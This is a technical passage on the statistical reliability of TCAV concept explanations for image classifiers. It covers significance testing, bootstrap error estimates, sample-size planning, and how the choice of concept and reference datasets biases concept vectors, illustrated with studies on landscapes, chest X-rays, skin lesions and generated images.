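The difference of means can also give a less accurate direction than LDA when some activations are very noisy. Suppose the concept signal is again $(1, 0)$, and the two units have independent noise with variances 1 and 100. With 50 images per set, the second coordinate of the difference of means has a variance of $100/50 + 100/50 = 4$. It is therefore typically off by 2, which puts the CAV about 63° from the signal. LDA divides that coordinate by its large variance and ends up about 1° off. The difference of means would need about 5,000 images per set to get within about 11°. Dividing the noisy unit's activations by ten beforehand wouldn't help, because the sensitivities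 would stay the same.

An analyst can at least notice random errors of 63°, because they would make the CAVs from two halves of the data disagree badly. A classifier's 39° tilt is the same in both halves, so the two CAVs can agree almost perfectly while pointing the wrong way.

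## What do repeated runs and significance tests establish?

Multi-run TCAV comes with a significance test, which Kim and colleagues proposed to tell a meaningful score from one that random images could produce. It typically uses 500 runs, each with the same concept images and a fresh reference set. If the scores from $s$ runs have mean $\bar T$ and standard deviation $q$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{q/\sqrt{s}}.$$

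A two-sided t-test converts $t$ into a p-value, the probability of getting a $t$ at least this far from zero if the true average were 0.5. Kim and colleagues halved the significance threshold to allow for two hypotheses, and they reported only concepts that passed. At one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but did not pass.

### The null hypothesis

Write $T(C, R)$ for the score from concept set $C$ and reference set $R$. The null hypothesis is

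$$H_0:\quad \mathbb{E}_R\,[\,T(C,R)\,] = 0.5,$$

where the average runs over all the reference sets that the analyst could have drawn. The concept set, the network, the layer and the class images all stay fixed. Rejecting $H_0$ therefore supports a narrow conclusion: with these particular striped photographs, the average score is not 0.5. It doesn't follow that other striped photographs would give a similar score.

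Failing to reject $H_0$ doesn't show that the concept is irrelevant. A concept that strongly raises the class score for half the images and strongly lowers it for the other half has a TCAV score of exactly 0.5.

### What current software does

The original TCAV library compares a concept's scores with scores from random images instead of with a fixed 0.5. Its plotting function, `plot_results()`, runs a two-sample t-test between the concept's scores and those of CAVs trained to separate one set of random images from another. The null hypothesis is that the two averages are equal. If the p-value exceeds 0.05, the function replaces the concept's bar with an asterisk.

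Google's LIT, an interactive tool for inspecting models, includes a similar check. LIT's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV* uses a classifier of film reviews as its example. A concept set of 28 sentences containing "acting", "actor" or "actress" scored about 0.91 for positive reviews, while sentences that mention music did not differ significantly from random ones.

Other libraries leave the test to the user. Captum's main TCAV function returns scores based on signs and magnitudes, but no p-value. *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* in PyTorch Concepts and the corresponding function in Xplique also return only scores. Published examples use far fewer than 500 runs. The example on the original library's PyPI page uses two random experiments, and Captum's tutorial uses four random sets.

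That tutorial also makes a statistical mistake when it compares the four "striped" scores with the four scores for the random side of the same classifiers. The random side's CAV is the striped CAV reversed, so each pair of scores adds up to 1, such as 0.98 and 0.02. SciPy's t-test function assumes two independent samples, which these are not. As a result, the test statistic is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as in a one-sample test against 0.5, and the apparent degrees of freedom double from 3 to 6. If the scores were normally distributed around 0.5, the tutorial's test would report a significant result about 18% of the time instead of 5%. The mistake is harmless for stripes and zebras, where the scores are close to 1, but it could mislead a user who copies the code for a weaker concept.

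### One concept set in every run

The larger problem is that all the runs share their concept images. Suppose that redrawing the reference set changes the score with a variance of 0.01, and that redrawing the concept set does the same. As a simple model, the score in run $j$ is

$$T_j = \theta + A + B_j,$$

where $\theta$ is the average over all concept and reference sets, $A$ is the error from the concept images and $B_j$ is the error from the reference images in that run. The analyst sees only the scatter of $B_j$, because $A$ is the same in every run. With 50 runs, the reported standard error is

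$$\sqrt{0.01/50} = 0.014.$$

If each team collects its own concept images, the variance of the average across teams is $0.01 + 0.01/50 = 0.0102$, a standard deviation of 0.10. The reported error is therefore seven times too small for conclusions about "striped" in general. An average of 0.60 would have a reported 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.63 and a $t$ of about 7, but it would be only about one standard error from 0.5 if the error included the variation between teams. Only about 22% of such intervals would contain $\theta$.

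Even a set of random images can pass a significance test as a concept. Suppose 50 random images serve as the "concept", and each run fits a difference of means between them and a fresh set of 50. If the network is linear after the chosen layer, each run scores 0 or 1. The mean of the 50 fixed images is slightly off centre by chance, which biases every run in the same direction. If the noise is normally distributed, the share of runs that score 1 is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. About 75% of these meaningless concepts would then be significant in a t-test against 0.5 with 50 runs, and about 91% with 500. More runs produce more false positives because they measure the chance offset more precisely.

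Random images can still serve as a control if the analyst treats them exactly like the concept. The analyst can draw, for example, 99 random sets of $n$ images, run each against the same number of reference sets as the concept, and compare the averages. If two of the 99 averages are at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's average, the p-value is $(2+1)/(99+1) = 0.03$. The null hypothesis is then that the concept set behaves like $n$ random images, which is much closer to what most analysts want to test. The two-sample test in the original library doesn't make this comparison between sets because it pools individual runs.

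### Redrawing both sets

The bootstrap estimates how much the score would vary with new images of both kinds, without collecting any. The analyst repeatedly resamples both sets with replacement and computes a new score each time. The standard deviation of these scores over, for example, 1,000 rounds estimates the standard error of a score from the full sets. Dividing it by $\sqrt{1000}$ would be a mistake, because the extra rounds add no new images. For a multi-run average, each round should draw one concept set, use it in all $s$ runs and record the mean score.

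The network processes every image only once, so with the difference of means the whole procedure costs very little. With an SVM, the repeated images may distort the fit. Split halves, which work for scores as well as for directions, avoid these repeats. If the score's variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, the score from each half has twice the variance $V_T$ of the full-sized score. The difference $\Delta$ between the two scores then satisfies

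$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] = 2 \cdot 2V_T = 4V_T,$$

so half the typical difference estimates the standard error. Scores of 0.72 and 0.52 from two halves suggest a standard error of about 0.10. One split gives a very rough figure, and averaging $\Delta^2$ over several random splits makes it steadier.

Neither method can measure variety that the collection lacks. If all the striped images came from one website, the bootstrap would estimate only how much results vary across new samples from that website.

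### Significance, importance and many concepts

Suppose that the average score is 0.51 and the runs have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 50 runs, $t$ is 0.7, far from significant. With 500 runs it is 2.2, with a p-value of about 0.03, and with 5,000 runs it is 7. The network and the size of the effect are the same in all three cases. In a class of 50 zebra images, a score of 0.51 is half an image more than an even split. The analyst chooses the number of runs, so a small p-value may show little more than that the analyst did many of them. An average score with an interval that allows for new concept images is more informative.

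Testing many concepts also raises the chance of false positives. Twenty concepts at four layers make 80 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05 about four of them would be significant even if every null hypothesis were true. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.000625, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which often suits an exploratory search better.

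The original library's plotting function applies a significance threshold of 0.05 to each concept and layer separately. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter, recommends a correction in practice but leaves it out of its own example because the example uses only ten random sets. That reason is mistaken, because the correction depends on the number of hypotheses, and the example has three (three concepts at one layer). A strict threshold also requires more random sets in the control described above, with at least 1,599 needed to reach a p-value of 0.000625.

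### Planning n, N and s

A small pilot can show how many images and runs a study needs. Suppose that the pilot has $n = 30$ concept images and $N = 100$ reference images per run. Redrawing only the reference set gives a score variance of 0.01, and bootstrapping the concept set as well gives 0.02, so the concept images account for the other 0.01. If each part shrinks in proportion to the number of images, the variance of an average over $s$ runs is

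$$\frac{0.01 \times 30}{n} + \frac{0.01 \times 100}{N s} = \frac{0.3}{n} + \frac{1}{N s}.$$

The analyst wants a 95% interval of about ±0.10, which requires a standard error of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0025. Even with unlimited reference images, this would take at least $0.3/0.0025 = 120$ concept images. With 150 concept images, the concept part of the variance is 0.002. That leaves 0.0005 for the reference part, so $Ns$ must be at least 2,000, for example ten runs with 200 reference images each.

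| Concept images, $n$ | Reference images per run, $N$ | Runs, $s$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 1 | 0.141 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 0.101 |
| 30 | 500 | 500 | 0.100 |
| 120 | 100 | 50 | 0.052 |
| 150 | 200 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 600 | 400 | 20 | 0.025 |

Increasing the number of runs from 50 to 500, with five times as many reference images in each run, lowers the standard error by 0.001. However many runs they do, an analyst with only 50 concept images should expect a standard error of at least 0.077 and report an interval of about ±0.15.

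If the score's variance has a floor that a larger $N$ doesn't lower, the reference part becomes $(a/N + b)/s$, where $a$ and $b$ come from a fitted curve. The curves from Wenkmann and Garreau can stand in for a pilot here. For logistic regression in BERT's layer 4, bringing the reference part down to 0.0005 would take 48 runs of 300 examples. For the difference of means at the same layer, three such runs would be enough. These curves can't help with choosing $n$, because they describe a fixed concept set. A pilot is also a noisy guide. A variance from ten independent redraws is typically off by almost half, so a cautious plan includes some spare images. (Whether to divide a fixed stock of reference images among runs depends on the trade-offs between multi-run TCAV and smooth votes.)

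### Five hundred runs on a landscape dataset

*A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) applies the 500-run protocol to three networks that predict from drone images whether insect traps will catch stoneflies or caddisflies. Such models, called species distribution models, help conservation planners map where a species lives. The dataset has 15 landscape concepts, such as "wetland" and "road", with 20 to 50 image patches each, and a pool of 1,450 random patches.

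In each run, de la Brosse and colleagues drew 500 random patches, computed the difference of means against all the patches for a concept, and calculated the TCAV score on test images. They repeated this 500 times with the same concept patches and trained network. The table gives some of the average scores for the class "present", with standard deviations over the runs in brackets. CerberusCNN is a small convolutional network that the team designed, and PicoViT is a small vision transformer.

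| Concept | CerberusCNN, stoneflies | ResNet-50, stoneflies | PicoViT, stoneflies | ResNet-50, caddisflies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | 0.85 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.85 (0.00) | 0.65 (0.00) |
| Building | 0.15 (0.00) | 0.10 (0.00) | 0.15 (0.00) | 0.65 (0.00) |
| Hedgerow | 0.30 (0.25) | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.85 (0.00) | 0.65 (0.00) |
| Linear body of water | 0.84 (0.08) | 0.79 (0.28) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.65 (0.00) |
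| Temporary grassland | 0.85 (0.00) | 0.30 (0.37) | 0.85 (0.00) | 0.35 (0.00) |

Natural features mostly counted towards stoneflies, while crops, roads and buildings counted against them. For 12 of the 15 concepts, the effect had the same sign in all three networks, which is better evidence than any number of reruns on one network. All the scores differed significantly from 0.5, and would still do so after correction for 90 tests (15 concepts, three networks, two insect groups), since the smallest $t$ is about 10.

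These p-values account for very little of the uncertainty, though. If concept and random patches are equally noisy, the random patches contribute 9% of the CAV variance for a concept with 50 patches, and 4% for one with 20. The rest comes from the concept patches, and the 500 runs don't measure it. The runs also understate the variance from the random patches, because two draws of 500 from a pool of 1,450 share about 172 patches on average.

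The many standard deviations of 0.00 are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. The test images included only about 20 with stoneflies and 23 with caddisflies, so a stonefly score of 0.85 means 17 out of 20. For caddisflies in ResNet-50, 14 of the 15 concepts scored either 0.65 or 0.35, which is 15 or 8 out of 23. Because these two scores add up to 1, they suggest that almost every concept split the images into the same two groups and differed only in which group counted toward the score. If so, a standard deviation of zero shows only that no draw of random patches reversed the direction. When some runs do reverse it, the average hides this. For example, the 0.79 for linear bodies of water is what we would get if 86% of the runs scored 0.90 and 14% scored 0.10.

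The test images are also a sample. For a score of 15 out of 23, the usual 95% interval for a proportion runs from 0.45 to 0.81, even if we treat neighbouring sites as independent. So a score of 0.65 with zero standard deviation across runs, and therefore an infinite $t$, is still compatible with an even split over other sites.

Repeating the runs also doesn't test how much the result depends on the analysts' choices. De la Brosse and colleagues scaled both the CAV and the gradients to length one, so each sensitivity is a cosine. They considered counting only sensitivities above 0.05, as some versions of the method do, but chose zero because fewer concepts then had the same direction for "present" and "absent" (12 of 75 cases instead of 27). With the threshold at 0.05, the score of isolated trees for stoneflies in PicoViT drops from 0.85 to 0.20. Most of the positive sensitivities therefore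 came from gradients within three degrees of perpendicular to the concept direction. Small cosines are normal in a space with many dimensions, so this doesn't prove that the effect is trivial, but the p-value can't determine whether it is.

PicoViT was also the least accurate network for caddisflies, and de la Brosse and colleagues consider its explanations of them meaningless. Twelve of its 15 concepts had an average score of 0.00 for "present", with standard deviations of at most 0.01 over the 500 runs.

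## How much do the sources of the concept and comparison images matter?

The variance formulas so far describe random error, which shrinks as the image sets grow. The population that the images come from also adds a bias, which drawing more images from it doesn't reduce. An analyst therefore can't tell from five hundred runs on one collection what another collection would have given.

### Where the CAV settles

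Let $\mu_c$ be the mean activation of all images in the concept source and $\mu_r$ the mean for the reference source. Schnoor and colleagues treat the CAV as a random vector, and for the difference of means its average is $\mu_c - \mu_r$ at any $n$ and $N$. If the analyst really wants some direction $\delta^*$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v - \delta^*\|^2 = \|\mu_c - \mu_r - \delta^*\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}.$$

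The first term on the right, the squared bias, contains neither $n$ nor $N$.

Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to stripes and one that responds to scenery. Close-ups of striped fabric have a mean activation of $(3, 0)$. One analyst compares them with random photographs, whose mean is $(1, 2)$, and gets the CAV $(2, -2)$. Another compares them with close-ups of plain fabric, whose mean is $(1, 0)$, and gets $(2, 0)$. The two CAVs are 45° apart. Suppose also that the network has learned to associate zebras with grassland, and its zebra score is $a_1 + 2a_2$. The sensitivities are then $2 - 4 = -2$ and $2$ for every zebra image, so the first analyst reports a TCAV score of 0 and the second a score of 1. The first analyst's sensitivity is negative because a step along $(2, -2)$ adds stripes but removes an equal amount of scenery, which has twice the weight in the zebra score. More images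 from the same sources would make each analyst more confident without resolving the disagreement.

With the same concept images and a different reference population, whose mean is $\mu_r'$, the gap between the two limits is

$$(\mu_c - \mu_r) - (\mu_c - \mu_r') = \mu_r' - \mu_r .$$

The concept no longer appears, so the disagreement depends only on the reference images. Neither analyst is necessarily wrong. Kim and colleagues allowed contrasting concepts as references, and a CAV from dotted to striped textures is a reasonable way to study "striped rather than dotted". "Striped rather than random" is vaguer, because its meaning depends on what the random collection contains.

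Taking the concept and comparison images from the same source is a simple precaution. If every image from that source shifts the activations by the same amount, perhaps because of the camera or the file compression, the subtraction cancels the shift. The shift stays in the CAV if, as is common, the striped textures come from a texture collection and the comparison images come from ImageNet.

Logistic regression has the same problem, because the limit that Wenkmann and Garreau derived also moves when the reference population changes.

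Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept images "rather arbitrary" and argue that earlier work largely overlooked it. In one of their own experiments, they used pure random noise as the comparison for "blue". They also showed that deliberately manipulating a CAV can shift the sensitivities of whole classes and drive TCAV scores towards 0 or 1, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This worst case doesn't show how far scores move when analysts choose their images in good faith.

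### Two probe datasets for one network

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how an ordinary choice of concept dataset affects explanations of a ResNet18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. For each of 32 concepts, they fitted one logistic-regression CAV using labels from ADE20k (19,733 images) and another using labels from Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden, and compared the two.

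The mean cosine was 0.087, an angle of about 85°, and the median was 0.078. Yet each CAV ranked new images from its own dataset well. These are some of the concepts, with the probability that the CAV ranks a random image with the concept above one without it:

| Concept | Ranking, ADE20k | Ranking, Pascal | Cosine between the CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Person | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
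| Chair | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Sofa | 0.96 | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| Rock | 0.93 | 0.83 | −0.02 |

The concept and comparison images for each CAV came from the same dataset, so a constant shift between the datasets can't be the main cause. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in what the datasets' images show. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms.

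A short formula shows how such companions get into a CAV. Suppose that a companion object appears in a share $p$ of the concept images and a share $q$ of the reference images, and that it adds its own signal $\gamma$ to the activations wherever it appears. The difference of means then settles at

$$\delta + (p - q)\,\gamma .$$

If 40% of the bed images show a dog, compared with 5% of the comparison images, the CAV for "bed" includes 0.35 of the dog signal. Random label errors mostly shorten the CAV, but an object that often appears with the concept changes the CAV's direction. In *Explaining Explainability*, for example, the CAV for "sidewalk" is closest to the CAVs for bicycle, road and hedge.

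Some of the 85° is probably sampling noise, though. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not report the cosine between CAVs from two halves of one dataset, and a concept that appears in 1% of Pascal has only about 60 training images. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the agreement between independent CAVs within each dataset. By the earlier angle formula, the measured cosine between datasets is about

$$\cos(v_A, v_B) \approx \cos(\delta_A, \delta_B)\,\sqrt{R_A R_B},$$

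where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the limits for unlimited images. If both agreements were 0.2, a measured cosine of 0.087 would correspond to 0.44 without noise. The low figure therefore establishes that two analysts would get very different CAVs, but not how much of the difference would survive in larger datasets.

The choice of dataset also affected methods that don't use CAVs. Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the network's output from the labelled concepts. For "hockey arena", the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. NetDissect, a method that labels individual units, gave about half of 123 units very different labels depending on the dataset. For example, it labelled one unit a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

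Later work on companions supports this. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, each with 50 images that showed the object and 50 that didn't. For each object, they then trained a second classifier to recognise 50 images that the first had wrongly accepted, so the second classifier for "horse" had no pictures of horses to learn from. The second classifiers still recognised their objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the originals, and the cosine between an object's two CAVs averaged 0.62. Choosing images by their position along the first CAV makes some overlap between the two CAVs inevitable, so these figures probably overstate how much the original CAVs depend on companions.

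Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and describe how to check this. The analyst records the network's predictions on the probe images, then resets its last layer and retrains it on those images to reproduce the predictions. The retrained layer matched only 63.7% of the scene network's predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. For a bird classifier tested on photographs from its own dataset, the retrained layer matched 89.3%.

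Matching the probe images to the training data is a sensible way to find out how the network treats familiar images, but it doesn't remove features that often appear with the concept. If most training photographs of beds include a lamp, a CAV learned from a well-matched probe dataset will reflect lamps as well as beds. To isolate the bed, the analyst has to balance such features across the concept and comparison images, as the species-balanced references did for bird attributes.

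### Chest X-rays from two collections

A medical study has the within-dataset baseline that the scene experiment lacked. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, fitted CAVs inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They compared CAVs for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, from two collections: NIH, with 108,948 X-rays, and CheXpert, with 224,316. Each CAV came from a batch of 250 X-rays with the condition and 250 without. They also averaged CAVs over many batches. These are the mean cosines:

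| CAVs compared | Within NIH | Within CheXpert | Between NIH and CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single batches | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Averages of batches | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

Averaging removed nearly all the random error. The increase within each collection is about what the angle formula predicts for averages of 100 independent batches. But the averaged CAVs from the two collections were still 66° apart.

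Correcting for noise gives a cosine of 0.42 between collections for both single batches and averages. The correction divides the measured cosine by the square root of the product of the two within-collection agreements, which gives $0.101/\sqrt{0.265 \times 0.218} = 0.42$ for single batches and $0.406/\sqrt{0.973 \times 0.966} = 0.42$ for averages. The single-batch cosine of 0.10 was therefore low mainly because of noise. The remaining gap between 0.42 and 1 comes from differences between the collections, which include their patients and how software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports.

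Maksudov and colleagues see the cosine of 0.41 as evidence that concept vectors generalise, because random vectors had cosines near zero. The two collections do share some signal, but an analyst who had only CheXpert would see an agreement of 0.97 and could easily conclude that the direction was settled.

The explanations also differed. Maksudov and colleagues used the averaged CAVs to highlight the relevant part of each X-ray and measured the overlap with marked regions, where 1 is a perfect match. For an enlarged heart, the overlap was 0.36 with the NIH vector and 0.22 with the CheXpert vector. An older method scored 0.29, so the new method looked better or worse than the old one depending on the collection.

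One remedy is to sample more collections. Suppose that the directions different collections would give with unlimited images deviate independently, and by similar amounts, from a shared direction. A between-collection cosine of 0.42 then implies that each has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.42} = 0.65$ with the shared direction. Averaging the directions from two collections would raise this to 0.77, and averaging ten would raise it to 0.94. These estimates are based on only two collections and one condition, but they suggest that adding images from a second hospital would help more than adding any number from the first.

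### Skin lesions and the images being explained

Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about skin lesions in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*. They trained 16 network designs on each of three image collections, BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK, to tell melanoma from harmless moles. For each of the 48 networks, they computed TCAV scores for eight signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks, on images from all three collections. They averaged the scores over groups of concepts, reversing some scores so that 1 always meant the medically expected effect.

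These averages barely depended on which collection the images came from. Each network's largest difference between collections averaged between 0.019 and 0.056 across networks, depending on the training collection and the group of concepts. The largest difference for any single network was 0.238.

This doesn't contradict the X-ray result, because Schwinghammer and colleagues took all their concept images from one dataset, derm7pt, with 96 to 392 images per concept. They changed the lesions whose classification they explained, not the source of the CAVs. They also used a layer just after the last convolutional one, where the scores can vary little if the rest of the network is close to linear. Averaging over concepts can also hide changes in opposite directions. The study offers some reassurance to a hospital that applies existing CAVs to its own patients, but it didn't test whether a hospital's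 own concept images would give the same CAVs.

### Concept images from a generator

Image generators could supply concept sets of any size from a text prompt. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared such images with real ones for 41 concepts. The researchers had 50 to 120 real images per concept and generated 200 with each of three models: Flux 1.1, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They computed CAVs near the end of four image classifiers.

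With Visual-TCAV, a variant that averages activations over image positions, the mean cosine between CAVs trained on real and synthetic images was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. The cosine varied widely between concepts and generators. For "cloister" it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion but 0.39 with GPT-Image-1, and for "cast iron" it was at most 0.31 with any generator.

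By this measure, generated images are not obviously worse than a second real dataset, since the two X-ray collections agreed at only 0.41 and the two scene datasets at 0.087. The comparison is loose because the networks and fitting methods differ, and because Astolfi and colleagues used the same reference images for the real and synthetic CAVs, which raises the agreement between them.

Astolfi and colleagues tested reliability by splitting each concept set into pairs of equal subsets with no shared images and comparing their CAVs. At every subset size, CAVs from synthetic images agreed with each other more than those from real images did, probably because the generated images are less varied. Less variety reduces random error but not the bias, so high split-half agreement is not evidence that a synthetic set can replace a real one.

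The explanations differed too. Visual-TCAV's importance scores changed by about 0.04 on average when synthetic images replaced real ones. That is a large change, because most of the scores from real images were below 0.15. Ordinary TCAV scores, with CAVs from the difference of means, agreed very well for some concepts and badly for others:

| Concept and class | Real images | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
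|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed, honeycomb | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Guitarist, electric guitar | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Leopard print, leopard | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Spotted, dalmatian | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Woven, overskirt | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

These scores are averages over four classifiers and two layers, and some of the lower ones varied widely between them. Different sets of real images could give equally conflicting scores. For dalmatians, "spotted" scored 0.94 with images from search engines, while "dotted" scored 0.17 with images from a texture dataset. The two words mean almost the same thing, so the image sources probably account for much of the difference.

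Astolfi and colleagues also edited the class images to remove the concept, for example by taking the grass out of photographs of golf balls. The importance score fell by 0.031 on average with CAVs from real images, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs from synthetic images. The synthetic-image CAVs often gave lower scores before the edit, which may explain part of the difference.

### When synthetic images can replace real ones

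Synthetic images improve the direction when their bias is smaller than the random error of the real images at hand. Let $c$ be the cosine between the CAV from a large synthetic set and the direction that unlimited real images would give. A CAV from $n$ real images and as many reference images has a cosine of about $\sqrt{D^2/(D^2+V)}$ with that direction, where $D$ is the distance between the two true means. The two are equally good when

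$$V = D^2\left(\frac{1}{c^2} - 1\right).$$

The table gives this as a number of real images for the two earlier noise levels, $50D^2$ per example (as in the made-up photographs) and $5D^2$ per example (as in the purpose-written stories).

| Cosine $c$ of the synthetic CAV | Equivalent real images, noise $50D^2$ | Equivalent real images, noise $5D^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 56 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 129 | 13 |
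| 0.90 | 426 | 43 |

An analyst with 20 real images and a noisy layer could therefore get a better direction from a typical generator's images. At $c = 0.6$, that direction would still be 53° from the target, which is too far to rely on a borderline TCAV score.

The analyst needs some real images to estimate $c$. The analyst computes one CAV from the real images and one from the synthetic images, using separate reference sets, then divides their cosine by the square root of the real CAV's reliability. If the cosine is 0.35 and the reliability, estimated from split halves, is 0.30, then $c$ is about $0.35/\sqrt{0.30} = 0.64$. This is a rough estimate because there are so few images, so it makes sense to try several generators and prompts and to check that the TCAV scores also agree.

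For common objects and textures that pass this check, synthetic images are a reasonable substitute for real ones, and they can help researchers decide which concepts are worth collecting real images for. They would be most useful in specialised fields, where labelled images are scarcest, but Astolfi and colleagues tested only everyday concepts. For atelectasis, for example, two large collections of real X-rays gave directions 66° apart, and nobody has yet shown that generated X-rays would give closer agreement.

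## Does a stable explanation describe the model correctly?

Suppose an analyst has plenty of images from several sources and gets a TCAV score of 0.95 for stripes and zebras in every run. The score is reliable, but it measures only how often a tiny step along the learned stripes vector raises the network's zebra score. If the vector also points towards grass, and grass raises the zebra score, the result could be 0.95 in every run even for a network that ignores stripes. To find such an error, the analyst has to change something other than the random draw, such as the layer, the trained network or the backgrounds of the images.

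### Why layers disagree

*Explaining Explainability* gives a mathematical reason why CAVs from two layers are rarely equivalent. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the layers and $a$ an activation vector at the earlier one. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if adding $v_1$ at the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding $v_2$ at the later one:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every input.}$$

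If $f$ only multiplies by a matrix $M$ and adds a constant, $v_2 = Mv_1$ works. But most networks also contain steps like the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single $v_2$ matches both. For smooth functions, the proof shows that a consistent pair exists only if $f$ is a linear map plus a constant plus a function that repeats exactly with every step of $v_1$. A network could learn such a function, but it would be a strange coincidence.

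TCAV uses infinitesimal steps, for which the chain rule gives

$$\nabla (g \circ f)(a) \cdot v_1 = \nabla g(f(a)) \cdot J_f(a)\, v_1,$$

where $g$ is the rest of the network and $J_f(a)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $a$. Seen from the later layer, the earlier score tests the direction $J_f(a)v_1$, which changes from image to image. The later score tests the same $v_2$ for every image. Two layers can therefore give different scores without either being wrong, perhaps because they represent different components of the concept.

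To compare scores with a known answer, the researchers built Elements, a dataset of synthetic images containing small shapes. They control each shape's colour, brightness, size, texture and position, and they define the classes, so they know which concepts an accurate network needs. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. The positive score is misleading because a cross is not a square. The accuracy of the linear classifiers did not reveal this problem, since they recognised the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer.

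Such conflicts are a minority. The researchers calculated the fraction $q$ of layers that had a score above that of random CAVs. Their consistency score is $|2q - 1|$, which is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This means that an average of about 8% and 7% of layers, respectively, disagreed with the majority. But at least a quarter of the layers disagreed in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ImageNet cases. An analyst who tests only one layer can't tell whether that layer belongs to the minority.

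### Entangled concepts

A CAV can also represent more than its label. The researchers made three versions of Elements that differed only in how colour and shape were paired. In the first, every combination was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was. The cosine between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept.

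The overlap changed the scores for the class "striped triangles". When colours were independent, only stripes and triangles scored high at several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too, although colour has nothing to do with the class. Suppose the class score rises by 1 per unit of triangle and doesn't change with red. A CAV made of one unit of red and 0.3 units of triangle then has a sensitivity of 0.3 for every image, so "red" gets a TCAV score of 1.

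The test set contained 2,374 images with striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly. *Explaining Explainability* takes this as a sign that the network probably did not use red. That is plausible but not conclusive, because red always indicated a triangle in this version. The network could have learned to let red raise the class score without needing it to classify any image correctly. Recolouring a triangle and measuring the change in the score would show whether it did.

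Directions for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative cosines with each other. A step towards red was also a step away from blue and green, so "red" could get a low score for a class that depends on blue. The paper recommends checking that the cosines between related concepts match the analyst's expectations.

### Position in the image

Flattening a convolutional layer gives the CAV a separate weight for every channel at every position. To see which positions matter, the analyst can fold the CAV back into its grid and compute its length at each position $(i, j)$ over the channels $c$:

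$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{ijc}^2}.$$

Where a CAV's spatial norm is close to zero, the gradient contributes almost nothing to the sensitivity. CAVs from images with stripes on the left had their largest norms on the left. These CAVs scored high for the class "striped triangles on the left", while CAVs for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random CAVs.

CAVs whose weights vary by position can be used deliberately to test whether a network is sensitive to where a concept appears. But a concept set can also have an accidental position bias, for example if its photographs always show the object in the centre. Flipping the images at random removes a left–right or top–bottom bias. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest a stronger remedy, giving each channel the same weight at every position. In their tests, this raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 83% to 85%,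 with far fewer weights to fit.

### Plausible scores from poor directions

A skin-cancer example in *Explaining Explainability* shows that a doubtful result can look convincing. The researchers trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for the signs that dermatologists look for, with 70 images per concept and 30 reference sets. With random reference images, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. With reference images that lacked the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar to each other. The researchers suspect that the shared reference images caused this.

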